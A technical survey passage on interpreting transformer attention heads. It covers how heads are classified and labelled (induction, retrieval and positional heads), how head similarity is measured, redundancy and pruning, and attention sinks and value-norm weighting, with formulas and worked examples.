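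- vertical and diagonal, a mixture of these
- block, where the input has two sentences and tokens attend within their own
- heterogeneous, which covers everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues hand-labelled about 400 attention maps from BERT models fine-tuned on several language tasks. They trained an image classifier on these labels and ran it on up to 1,000 examples per task. The classifier's F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 0.86 on the labelled maps. The share of maps classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on a task about duplicate questions. They thought these maps were the most likely to reflect linguistic structure, but called the share an upper bound, since a map with no structure would also count as heterogeneous.

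Later work gives reason to doubt that the heterogeneous heads are the useful ones. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied the same classes to the heads that consistently survived pruning. These heads were not especially likely to have heterogeneous maps, but they had a considerably higher share of block and vertical maps than the full set of 144 heads.

A head's class can also change when researchers measure something other than raw weights. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the classification after removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. Vertical patterns became less common and block and diagonal ones more common, while the share of heterogeneous patterns barely changed. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced how much each input token contributed to a head's result. By this measure, vertical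 and diagonal heads behaved much like heterogeneous ones, because their input vectors already mixed information from many tokens. Block patterns remained visible only up to layer 4.

Researchers also choose which classes to use. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) sorted the 384 heads of the larger BERT into four classes: dense, diagonal, vertical, and both dense and vertical. It had no block class. It found that a head's pattern was consistent across inputs, so its groups are not arbitrary, even though they differ from those in other papers. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) uses three types: heads that put most of their weight on the first tokens, heads with a few other dominant tokens, and heads with broad attention. Llama models have many heads of the first type, while Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have many of the broad type. The paper warns that the types "should not be read as functional head labels".

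Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for the functions of heads. They took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that marks who does what in a sentence, such as the buyer and seller in a sale. To rule out heads that just attend to neighbours, they dropped sentences where the linked words were fewer than two tokens apart. For every head, they took the largest attention weight between linked words and averaged it over the sentences. Two heads averaged 0.201 and 0.209, above the 99th percentile for all heads.

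This result is weaker than it sounds. If the percentile refers to the 144 averages, the top two will lie above it whatever the heads attend to. Kovaleva and colleagues describe it as "limited evidence", and disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any of their tasks. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal attention maps, which means they attended mostly to nearby words. Related words are so often neighbours in English that the researchers couldn't tell whether these heads tracked the relations or just position.

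Giving every token the same weight disables a head by removing its learned attention pattern, though the head still outputs a plain average of the value vectors. Some heads were harmful, and disabling the right one improved results by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer improved one task by 3.2 points.

The same experiment produced one of Kovaleva and colleagues' better-supported labels. Two tasks that involve comparing sentences depended on the same two heads. The researchers then inspected the attention maps of these heads and found high weights on words that occur in both sentences. They had measured the heads' effect before labelling them, and the label explains why the heads matter for these tasks in particular. They found no similar explanation for the heads that mattered in other tasks.

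### Induction heads

Many properties of words are correlated in natural text, which makes it hard to tell which one a head responds to. Olsson and colleagues avoid this problem by testing heads on random tokens.

Induction heads continue a sequence that has occurred before. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it would make "sat" more likely. This usually takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so B's position records that A came before. The induction head can then attend to positions that follow an A.

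By their definition, an induction head must do two things on a repeated random sequence: attend to the token that came next last time (prefix matching), and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). To measure prefix matching, they generate 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, repeat the sequence four times, and put a start token in front. The score is the average weight that goes from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences:

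$$S_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\;\;\sum_{j \le i,\; x_{j-1} = x_i} A_{ij}$$

x_i is the token at position i, and R is the set of positions after the first repeat. The inner sum adds up the weight on all matching positions, of which there are three by the fourth repeat. If each were averaged separately, even a perfect head could score only 0.5, but Olsson and colleagues report scores up to 0.94. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also scores an ideal head at 1. The paper also explains the use of random tokens, which keep ordinary word statistics from affecting the result, since a model can predict "York" after "New" without attending to earlier tokens.

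To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output directly into changes in the scores of possible next tokens, then calculate how much of the increase goes to the attended token. The result ranges from -1 to 1. Copying depends on the value matrix and the output projection, so an attention map alone is not enough to identify an induction head.

Later studies sometimes use the attention score alone. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that a high prefix-matching score is specific enough. In Llama-3-8B, it found that about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. But the two scores can come apart, as in these three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues examined:

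| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

All three count as induction heads, but two of them do more than repeat tokens. When a sentence repeats an earlier one in another language, the translation head attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. Olsson and colleagues think later layers process its output further, which would explain its low copying score. They tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, the head put about 65% of its weight on earlier lines with the same combination. These are only a few examples, but they show that a head can pass a narrow test while doing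 something broader on other text.

The scores also depend on how the test is run. Olsson and colleagues note that some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores when the test has no start token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran the test on a model that processes both text and speech. The pattern of high-scoring heads was similar whether the random tokens came from text, speech or both, but the strength of the scores varied. The ranking of heads is therefore more reliable than any fixed threshold.

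### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle could answer. A head scores a hit when its largest weight falls on a token in the needle and the model writes that same token at that step. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens for which head h scores a hit, then

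$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head with hits on nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions in each text. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1.

In models from four families, between 3% and 6% of heads passed the 0.1 threshold, while 45% to 73% never scored a hit. That threshold is low, since a head can pass it while missing nine tokens out of ten. The label also fits some heads better than others. In one version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads scored at least one hit in every context. Weaker heads responded only to certain contexts or parts of a needle, such as "eating a sandwich" but not "in Dolores park".

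Wu and colleagues then switched heads off and tested the models on new needles that had not been used to choose those heads. With the top 50 retrieval heads off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads cut the F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1%, while switching off random heads made no significant difference. Consistent with the label "retrieval head", switching these heads off had little effect on exam questions that the model answered directly from memory, but it hurt when the model reasoned step by step and had to refer back to the question.

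The score still misses some heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it counts only word-for-word copying, so a head that finds a passage for the model to paraphrase may score zero. The score also considers only a head's largest weight. A head that gives 0.5 to the first token and 0.4 to the right word in the needle scores zero, while a head that gives the right word 0.02 counts as a hit if all its other weights are smaller.

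The retrieval score doesn't measure whether the head's own output promotes the token, which is part of the definition of an induction head. Induction heads can also score well, because once the model has written "eating a", an induction head may attend to "sandwich" in the needle, which counts toward the retrieval score. Wu and colleagues describe retrieval heads as redirecting information and induction heads as inferring a pattern, but the score alone can't distinguish them.

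### A census of every head in one model

These studies each start with a function and look for heads that perform it. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, instead classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in the decoder Mistral-7B. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, recorded the attention weights at 102,400 reading positions, and sorted the weight into twelve operations according to which token received it.

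Before doing so, he set aside the attention sinks. He counted as sinks the start token, the first 64 positions of each passage, newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of the passage's weight. Together they took 60% of all attention. The rest was distributed as follows:

| Where the weight lands | Share of non-sink weight (%) |
|---|---|
| The reading token itself | 7.2 |
| The previous token | 8.1 |
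| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1 |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4 |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7 |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4 |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (induction) | 3.4 |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5 |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8 |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back (outside the twelve operations) | 17.3 |

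Oskin next calculated how much of each head's non-sink weight went to its largest operation. He classed 1 head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The median head's largest operation received only 23% of that weight. Attending to the previous token was the largest operation for 214 heads, but these results suggest that a label as specific as "previous token" accurately describes hardly any head in the model.

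The result depends on the categories. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, one of which covers local attention, 191 heads were near-pure local heads, 159 mixed two families, and 674 mixed local attention with attention to distant words. He notes that near-pure heads like those reported in earlier studies appear in his data only after this merger.

Whether a head looks specialised depends partly on how its attention is categorised. A hypothetical head might give 30% of its weight to the reading token, 30% to the previous token, 30% to tokens 2 to 8 back, and 10% to distant words. If these are separate categories, the largest holds only 30% and the head looks diffuse, but if the first three are combined into one local category, that category holds 90% and the head looks specialised. The treatment of leftover attention also affects the result. When Oskin counted distant function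 words as a separate operation, the number of mixed heads rose from 18 to 91.

The categories also differ greatly in size. At the 1,500th token of a passage, more than 1,300 tokens lie at least 65 back, even excluding the passage's first 64, but only one is the previous token. A head that spread its weight evenly would therefore appear to favour distant words. Distant content words received the most weight in 490 heads, but some of these heads may just attend broadly.

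A head can show a mixture of operations over a whole text without doing several at once. It might give all its weight to the previous token at half of the positions and all its weight to the current token at the others. Its pooled shares would then match those of a head that always splits its weight equally between the two. Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but the pooled shares are equally consistent with heads that switch between operations.

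A head with mixed attention can still have a recognisable role. Oskin identified 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. He predicted the model's next token by copying the token that followed the occurrence they attended to. He chose the heads on half of a set of novels and tested them on the other half. Adding this rule to a predictor based on word statistics increased its agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the latest occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best method that chose an occurrence from the text alone added just under 1 point.

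Thirteen heads were among the 16 whichever half he used. One of them, head 20 in layer 20, gives only 3% of its weight to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and 5% to the earlier occurrences themselves, so a rule based on the share of weight would probably miss it. Oskin regards these heads as the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues, identified by what they help to predict. He measured where they attend and what that predicts, but he did not switch any of them off, so he hasn't established that the model depends on them.

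### How categories, thresholds and texts change the count

Voita and colleagues found clearly positional heads, while Oskin found almost none. Voita and colleagues counted only each head's largest weight, which makes a head look more specialised than counting all of its weight. This may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because their positional heads gave the token with the largest weight more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The models and texts probably matter too. A small encoder that reads sentences of 8 or 24 tokens has fewer tokens to spread its attention over than a large decoder that reads 2,048 tokens of a novel. To separate these explanations, someone would have to apply both rules to the same model.

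The choice of text may also explain why induction looks important in some studies and minor in Oskin's. In a random sequence repeated four times, every token after the first copy has an earlier match, and that match is the only clue to what comes next. In a novel, long repeats are rare and the model has many other clues. A head can therefore score highly on this test and still spend little attention on induction in ordinary prose.

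Even with fixed categories, the number of specialised heads can depend heavily on the threshold. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) counts heads in video-generating models whose specialisation score rises by more than 0.1 during training. Three training runs of the same model gave 15, 81 and 16 such heads, mainly because many heads lie close to the threshold and small differences between runs determine whether they are counted. The finding that some heads specialise was stable across runs, but their number was not. A count of specialised heads is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of scores around the threshold.

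The choice of score can change which heads rank highest. *Inherited Heads* (2026) searched three models that process audio for heads that track speakers. It ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the relevant stretch of audio, and separately by how selective they were. The two rankings were only weakly related in all three models. A head that attends to all audio will also attend a lot to the relevant stretch, even if it doesn't distinguish between speakers.

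This problem, which Voita and colleagues also addressed with their positional baseline, suggests when a label is justified. The head should do better than a simpler rule that would produce the same attention, and it should do so on text that researchers did not use to select it. Switching it off should also harm the labelled behaviour more than switching off a random head does. The strongest retrieval heads come closest to meeting these conditions, while BERT's frame-semantic heads fail the last one. Even a justified label covers only the behaviour that researchers tested. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found is also an induction head, and researchers have found heads with several behaviours in the commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5.

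## Comparing attention maps to find similar heads

A head's label depends on the categories that researchers choose, as Oskin's counts show. Comparing heads' attention maps directly avoids that choice. Two heads are similar if they attend to the same tokens in the same text, so researchers need only a way to measure the distance between their maps. Some then treat similar heads as candidates for removal, assuming that heads with similar maps have similar functions.

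### Jensen-Shannon distance and cosine similarity

Take the weights p and q that two heads give from the same reading position, and let m be their average, (p + q)/2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far p and q each lie from this average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

In the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a weight of zero adds nothing to its head's sum. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for heads with identical weights and 1 for heads that attend to no token in common.

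Suppose one head gives four tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The averages are 0.65, 0.25, 0.1 and 0. With base-2 logarithms, the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two heads from these averages are 0.0105 and 0.0096. Their mean, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.0100, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.10. Natural logarithms would give a distance of 0.083, so distances from different studies are comparable only if they use the same base.

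Cosine similarity treats the weights as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

For the same two heads, the cosine similarity is 0.49 / (0.735 × 0.678) = 0.983. Attention weights are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

The two measures can rank pairs of heads differently. Suppose two heads both give 0.9 to a separator token, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to a verb and the other to a noun. Their cosine similarity is 0.988, slightly higher than that of the pair above, but their Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.32, about three times that of the pair above. Cosine similarity multiplies the weights together, so the largest ones dominate it. If we exclude the separator and rescale the remaining weights, the heads attend to no token in common, and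 both measures put them as far apart as possible.

Researchers usually compare whole heads by averaging the distance over reading positions and texts. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) instead flattens each map into one long vector and takes the cosine similarity between vectors. It then averages a head's similarity to the heads in its layer to get a "commonness" score. Flattening gives more influence to positions with narrow attention, because the squares of their weights add up to more.

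### Similar maps can write unrelated things

Neither measure uses the value vectors, so two heads with almost the same map can have very different outputs. If, after the output projection, one of the heads that lie 0.10 apart has the value vector (1, 0) at every position and the other has (0, 1), their outputs are orthogonal. Each head's weights sum to 1, so the first adds (1, 0) to the residual stream and the second adds (0, 1).

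Heads with different maps can also produce the same output. If both heads had the value vector (1, 0) at every position, their outputs would be identical even if they attended to entirely different tokens. Real value vectors vary from position to position, so most cases lie between these extremes, but we can't determine where from the distance between maps alone.

In decoders whose heads share values, similar attention maps are somewhat better evidence that heads do similar things, because the heads take similar averages of the same vectors. Their results can still differ because each head has its own part of the output projection.

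The gap between maps and function is more obvious across different models, because models of different sizes can attend to much the same tokens without being equally capable. *IAM* (2025), a paper on speeding up large models with the attention maps of small ones, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.954 between the maps of different-sized Qwen2 models. The similarity was only 0.568 between models from different series, though their different tokenisers complicated the comparison.

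### Comparing all 144 heads of BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* compared the heads of the smaller BERT in this way. Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons the main subject of *On Attention Redundancy*. They ran the model on up to 1,000 examples from each of eight language tasks, measured the distance between every pair of heads, and averaged the results into a 144-by-144 table, which they call a redundancy matrix.

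The comparison used seven measures, all adjusted to run from 0 to 1, to avoid depending on any single one. Four compare the two heads' weights one reading position at a time: Jensen-Shannon distance, cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. The other three (distance correlation, the Procrustes coefficient and canonical correlation) compare whole maps.

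By all seven measures, heads in the same or neighbouring layers tended to be more similar than heads in distant layers. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* found the same tendency in the larger BERT and in an image model. But how the layers grouped depended on the measure. The four position-by-position measures separated the first four layers, the middle six and the last two. The three whole-map measures gave less distinct groups and put the middle ten layers close together.

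Fine-tuning changed the overall pattern very little, though a few heads may still have changed a lot. For CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the matrices before and after fine-tuning differed by 0.035 on average. That average covers 10,296 pairs of heads, and each head belongs to only 143 of them. If fine-tuning had moved one head by 0.5 relative to all the others, the average would have risen by about 0.007.

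The matrices also correlated strongly across all eight tasks, and somewhat more strongly between tasks of the same kind. When Bian and colleagues replaced the sentences with random token sequences of various lengths, they were surprised to find a very similar pattern.

### Why the pattern survives random text

Sequences of random tokens contain no verbs with objects and no pronouns that refer back to names. If heads are as similar on these sequences as they are on real sentences, most of their similarity can't come from shared linguistic functions.

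Bian and colleagues suggest that BERT's input format is responsible, because every input contains the special tokens that receive much of the attention in many heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* gives some support for this, because the layers where separators receive most of the attention, 6 to 10, almost match the group of six middle layers that Bian and colleagues found. The explanation fits the last two layers less well, because deep heads often attend to punctuation, which should be rare in random sequences.

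Other attention patterns would also appear on random text because, like attention to separators, they don't depend on the text's meaning. A head that attends to the previous token does so whatever the token is, and a head that spreads its weight evenly can do so over any input.

A similarity score can group together heads that do different jobs, because specialised heads can attend to separators whenever their function doesn't apply, as *What Does BERT Look At?* observed. Suppose one head links objects to their verbs, another links determiners to their nouns, and each function applies at 10% of positions. If both heads put all their weight on the separator everywhere else, their maps are identical at 80% of positions and have nothing in common at the other 20%. Their average Jensen-Shannon distance is then 0.2, much less than the average of nearly 0.6 between heads in BERT models that Bian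 and colleagues trained themselves. On random tokens, where neither function applies, the distance could fall to zero.

To test how much of the similarity comes from the special tokens, one could exclude them and rescale the remaining weights, as Vig and Belinkov did for GPT-2. One could also compare heads only at positions where at least one of them attends to ordinary words.

How similar heads are also varies between models. *ProxyAttn* (2025) estimates which parts of a long text matter by computing scores for only a few representative heads. On texts of 128,000 tokens, one representative was enough for all 32 heads in a Llama model, while a Qwen model typically needed about four. The method only requires heads to give high scores to roughly the same parts of the text.

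### Dropout and pruning

Clark and colleagues had suggested that heads might become similar because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Bian and colleagues tested this by training BERT-style models from scratch with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They varied dropout in the attention mechanism, in the linear layers that combine the heads, and in both.

The result depended on the similarity measure. Distance correlation showed heads becoming steadily more alike as dropout increased. Jensen-Shannon distance showed them becoming more alike up to a rate of 0.2, then less alike, then much more alike at the highest rates. Dropout in the linear layers had a larger effect than dropout in the attention mechanism, the kind Clark and colleagues had in mind. The average Jensen-Shannon distance stayed between roughly 0.56 and 0.61 at all dropout rates, including zero,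 so dropout seems to adjust the similarity of heads but is unlikely to be its main cause.

Bian and colleagues also used the redundancy matrix to prune heads before fine-tuning the model as usual. They computed the matrix from random sequences, clustered similar heads and kept one head from each cluster. The method needs no task data, so the same selection of heads can be used for every task.

On four of the eight tasks, Bian and colleagues could remove 85% of the heads, leaving 22, and performance fell by less than 5%. On two others, they could remove 75%, leaving 36. The exceptions were CoLA and STS-B, a task about how similar two sentences are. They suspect that small validation sets made these results unstable. Matrices computed from random text may also hide the grammatical differences between heads that CoLA requires, though this would not obviously explain STS-B.

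This is a useful engineering result, but it is weak evidence that the removed heads duplicated the ones that remained. The model was fine-tuned after pruning, so the remaining heads could adapt to the task. Bian and colleagues also left comparisons with other pruning methods to future work. Without a comparison to 22 heads chosen at random, we can't tell whether choosing by similarity helped or whether these tasks require few heads.

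### Rebuilding a head's keys and values from other heads

Newer measures compare the vectors inside heads. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the query, key or value vector of one head can be calculated from those of a few others. For each target head, a linear regression finds the best fixed formula for turning the other heads' vectors into the target's. The quality of the fit is

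$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert k_t - \hat{k}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert^2}$$

where k_t is the target head's true key at token t, the hat marks the predicted key, and the bar marks the average key. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

On 150 sequences of web text in Llama-3.1 8B, three reference heads predicted a target head's keys with a mean R² of 0.71, and five with a mean of 0.76. Single heads predicted each other less well. One passage in the paper reports an R² above 0.5 for 75% of pairs, but another reports it for roughly half.

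Before training, a single head predicted another with an average R² below 0.05. The paper also proves that one randomly initialised head can't predict another well, because a head's keys depend on only a limited set of directions in the residual stream. If the stream varies equally in every direction, a random head with keys of 128 entries captures about 128/4,096, or 3%, of what another head reads from a stream 4,096 entries wide. Five such heads capture about 16%, so the baseline for the R² of 0.76 from five trained heads is about 0.16.

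Training could produce this predictability by teaching heads to read the same directions, or by concentrating the residual stream in a few directions so that all heads receive similar inputs. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, the directions that heads in a layer read for their keys overlapped more as training went on, which supports the first explanation for keys. The overlap grew more slowly for queries and hardly at all for values. But values also became quite predictable when the regression used several heads, which suggests that changes in the stream may contribute too. Testing random heads on the residual stream of a trained model would help to separate the two explanations.

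The researchers used the regressions to halve the key-value cache by storing keys and values for half of the heads and calculating the rest when needed. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B. These losses are substantial given that the vectors seemed highly predictable. A regression can miss a quarter of the variation in a key, and R² doesn't measure whether the missing part affects the model's accuracy.

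Keys were easier to replace than values. On a set of maths tests, the Llama model lost the following amounts of accuracy when the researchers rebuilt half of its keys, half of its values, or half of both:

| Rebuilt vectors | Average accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.77 | – |
| Half the keys | 34.80 | 1.97 |
| Half the values | 32.47 | 4.30 |
| Half the keys and half the values | 30.04 | 6.73 |

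We would expect this if heads are more similar in where they attend than in what they output. But two heads with interchangeable keys can still have different attention maps, because their queries may differ.

The regressions also worked less well on kinds of text they had not been fitted on. On a programming benchmark, the model scored 58% with its full cache. With half of the keys and values rebuilt, it scored 40% using regressions fitted on programming problems, 20% using ones fitted on maths problems, and 13% using ones fitted on psychology questions. The relations between heads therefore depend partly on the kind of text, unlike the stable pattern of map distances in BERT.

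*Learning to Forget Attention* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) instead compares a head with its own input. It calls attention redundant when a linear function of the current position's vector can predict what attention adds there, and it puts 34% of heads in GPT-2 models in its most redundant group. The score measures prediction error relative to the size of the output, without first subtracting the average output. A head that writes the same vector at every position would therefore score as perfectly redundant, even if the model relies on that vector.

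### Comparing what heads produce

Other studies compare head outputs. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) found that nearly all heads in the last layers of its model had similar maps, with the weight concentrated in a few columns. It therefore measured the similarity between a head's output vectors at different positions, which shows, for example, how strongly the head links repeated tokens.

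*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of the entries in two heads' vectors, one per head, that rise and fall together across many questions. It then looks for further pairs of combinations and adds up the strength of their correlations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how similar each head's outputs are for every pair of examples, then checks whether these similarities match between the two heads.

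Two heads can score high on these measures without having the same effect. Suppose that on each text one head writes (a, 0) and another writes (−a, 0), where a varies from text to text. Their outputs cancel, but canonical correlation, CKA and R² all give a perfect score because either output can be calculated from the other. These measures detect shared information, so to find out whether two heads push the model in the same direction, researchers would have to directly compare their outputs after the projection.

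Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, compared both maps and outputs in the Differential Transformer. In this design each head computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other:

$$\mathrm{head} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V$$

The factor λ is learned, and the resulting weights can be negative. Kong and colleagues found that the heads of a Differential Transformer they trained were less similar than those of a standard transformer, both in their attention maps, measured by cosine distance, and in their value-based features, measured by CKA. Because the Differential Transformer usually has fewer, wider heads, they also trained a standard transformer with half as many heads, each twice as wide. That change alone did not make its maps less similar.

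Subtraction itself can explain part of the difference in the maps. In the earlier example, two heads each give 0.9 to a separator and 0.1 to different words. If each subtracts 0.8 from its weight on the separator, the cosine similarity of their maps falls from 0.988 to 0.5, although each head still picks out the same words as before. Kong and colleagues found that the two maps inside a differential head overlap strongly except on the tokens with the highest weights, so subtraction probably removes much of what heads have in common. The result for features is better evidence that the heads differ in substance, because CKA subtracts the average output before it compares heads, so a constant contribution from a separator doesn't affect it.

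Kong and colleagues also added a similar subtraction to the outputs of existing models and trained them a little further. The heads became less aligned. The average score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 11 tests rose from 60.2 to 64.2, compared with at most 61.9 after ordinary further training on the same data. But two of the 11 tests account for about 90% of the improvement, so it is hard to conclude that less similar heads are better in general.

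### Comparing weights without any text

Measures that use activations depend on the chosen text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, avoid this by comparing the learned matrices themselves. In the smallest GPT-2, each head's query matrix reads 64 directions out of the 768 in the residual stream. The same applies to keys and values, and the output matrix writes to 64 directions. The Projection Kernel measures how much two such sets of directions overlap:

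$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The angles θ_i are measured between the closest directions in the two sets, then the next closest, and so on. The score is 64 if the sets coincide and 0 if they are fully perpendicular. Two random sets score about 5.3 on average.

Yamagiwa and colleagues checked the measure against heads with known functions. Earlier research had identified groups of GPT-2 heads that help complete sentences with the right person's name, including induction heads and heads that copy names. If overlap reflects function, pairs of heads from the same group should score higher than other pairs. They did in about 81% of comparisons, the best result of the five measures tested.

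These pairs are much harder to find than this figure suggests, because only 15 of the 10,296 possible pairs consist of two induction heads. On a stricter score, which measures how many of the top-ranked pairs are correct and has a maximum of 1, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.047. This was again the best result and well above chance, but in most pairs with high overlap, the two heads did not belong to the same known group. The labels come from a single task, so some of these pairs may share functions that nobody has identified yet.

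## When a head attends but reads almost nothing

A head can give one token nearly all of its attention weight and still copy almost nothing from it. Tokens that receive such weight, called attention sinks, are common in language models, and in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B they took 60% of the raw attention. Attention maps make it easy to mistake this weight for copied information. Comparing heads by their matrices or outputs takes more work but avoids that error.

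### Why the weight goes to a token with nothing to read

A head's attention weights at each position must sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing the head can use. Suppose a head links objects to their verbs and the current token is a comma. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add an average of unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. It can avoid this by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The head's output is then also close to zero, and the residual stream barely changes.

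In the earlier example, four tokens have weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Suppose the first token's value vector has a norm (length) of 0.1 and the other three value vectors each have a norm of 5.

| Token | Weight | Value norm | Weight × norm | Share of the sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 15 |
| Second | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 42 |
| Third | 0.03 | 5 | 0.15 | 25 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 | 17 |

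The first token gets 90% of the weight but accounts for only about 15% of the summed contributions. The contributions add up to 0.59, which is the largest norm the head's output could have. With even weights they would add up to 3.78, so attending mostly to the first token reduces that sum by more than 80%.

In a decoder, the first token is well suited to be a sink because every position can attend to it and its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Gu and colleagues found that this token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key would normally produce low scores, but the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its scores are high anyway. Gu and colleagues compare the token to a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the input.

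### Weighting attention by value norm

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the norm of what each token contributes instead of its weight alone. If f(x_j) is token j's transformed vector, meaning its value vector after the output projection, its contribution to position i has the norm

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

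which is the quantity in the fourth column of the table above.

They applied this measure to the smaller BERT, using the Wikipedia text from *What Does BERT Look At?*. The separators and punctuation marks that had received so much attention weight contributed little. Across all heads and positions, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the norm of its transformed vector was −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Separators therefore tended to have short vectors where they received a lot of attention. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing, and it would explain why small changes to that attention hardly affected BERT's loss.

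Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector norm averaged 22% of its mean, so the norm typically scales a token's contribution by a factor of about 0.8 to 1.2. Common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between norm and rarity, while average attention weight was almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

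Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on word alignment, where people can check the results. They trained German-to-English translation models and predicted which German word each English word corresponds to, using either the attention weights or the norms. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, averaged over five training runs. Two standard word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. For the weights and norms, they had matched attention to the English word the decoder had just read. When they matched it to the word the decoder was about to write, the best error rates rose to 47.7% and 41.4%. Norms did better in both tests, but a large norm did not reliably identify a good layer. The layer with the largest contributions had the lowest error rate in the first test but an error rate of 83% in the second.

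Norms also don't measure direction. In the four-token example, the second token's contribution has a norm of 0.25, and the norms of the third and fourth add up to 0.25. If the second vector points exactly opposite to the other two, all three cancel, and the whole output comes from the sink. To find out how much a head adds, researchers have to sum the vectors and then measure the norm of the sum.

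### A head that is dormant on prose and active on code

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that the activity of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B depends clearly on the kind of text. The head puts its weight on a sink when the text is from Wikipedia, but attends to many different tokens when it is code from GitHub. When they set the head's values to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia. Someone who tested this head only on Wikipedia would conclude that the model could do without it.

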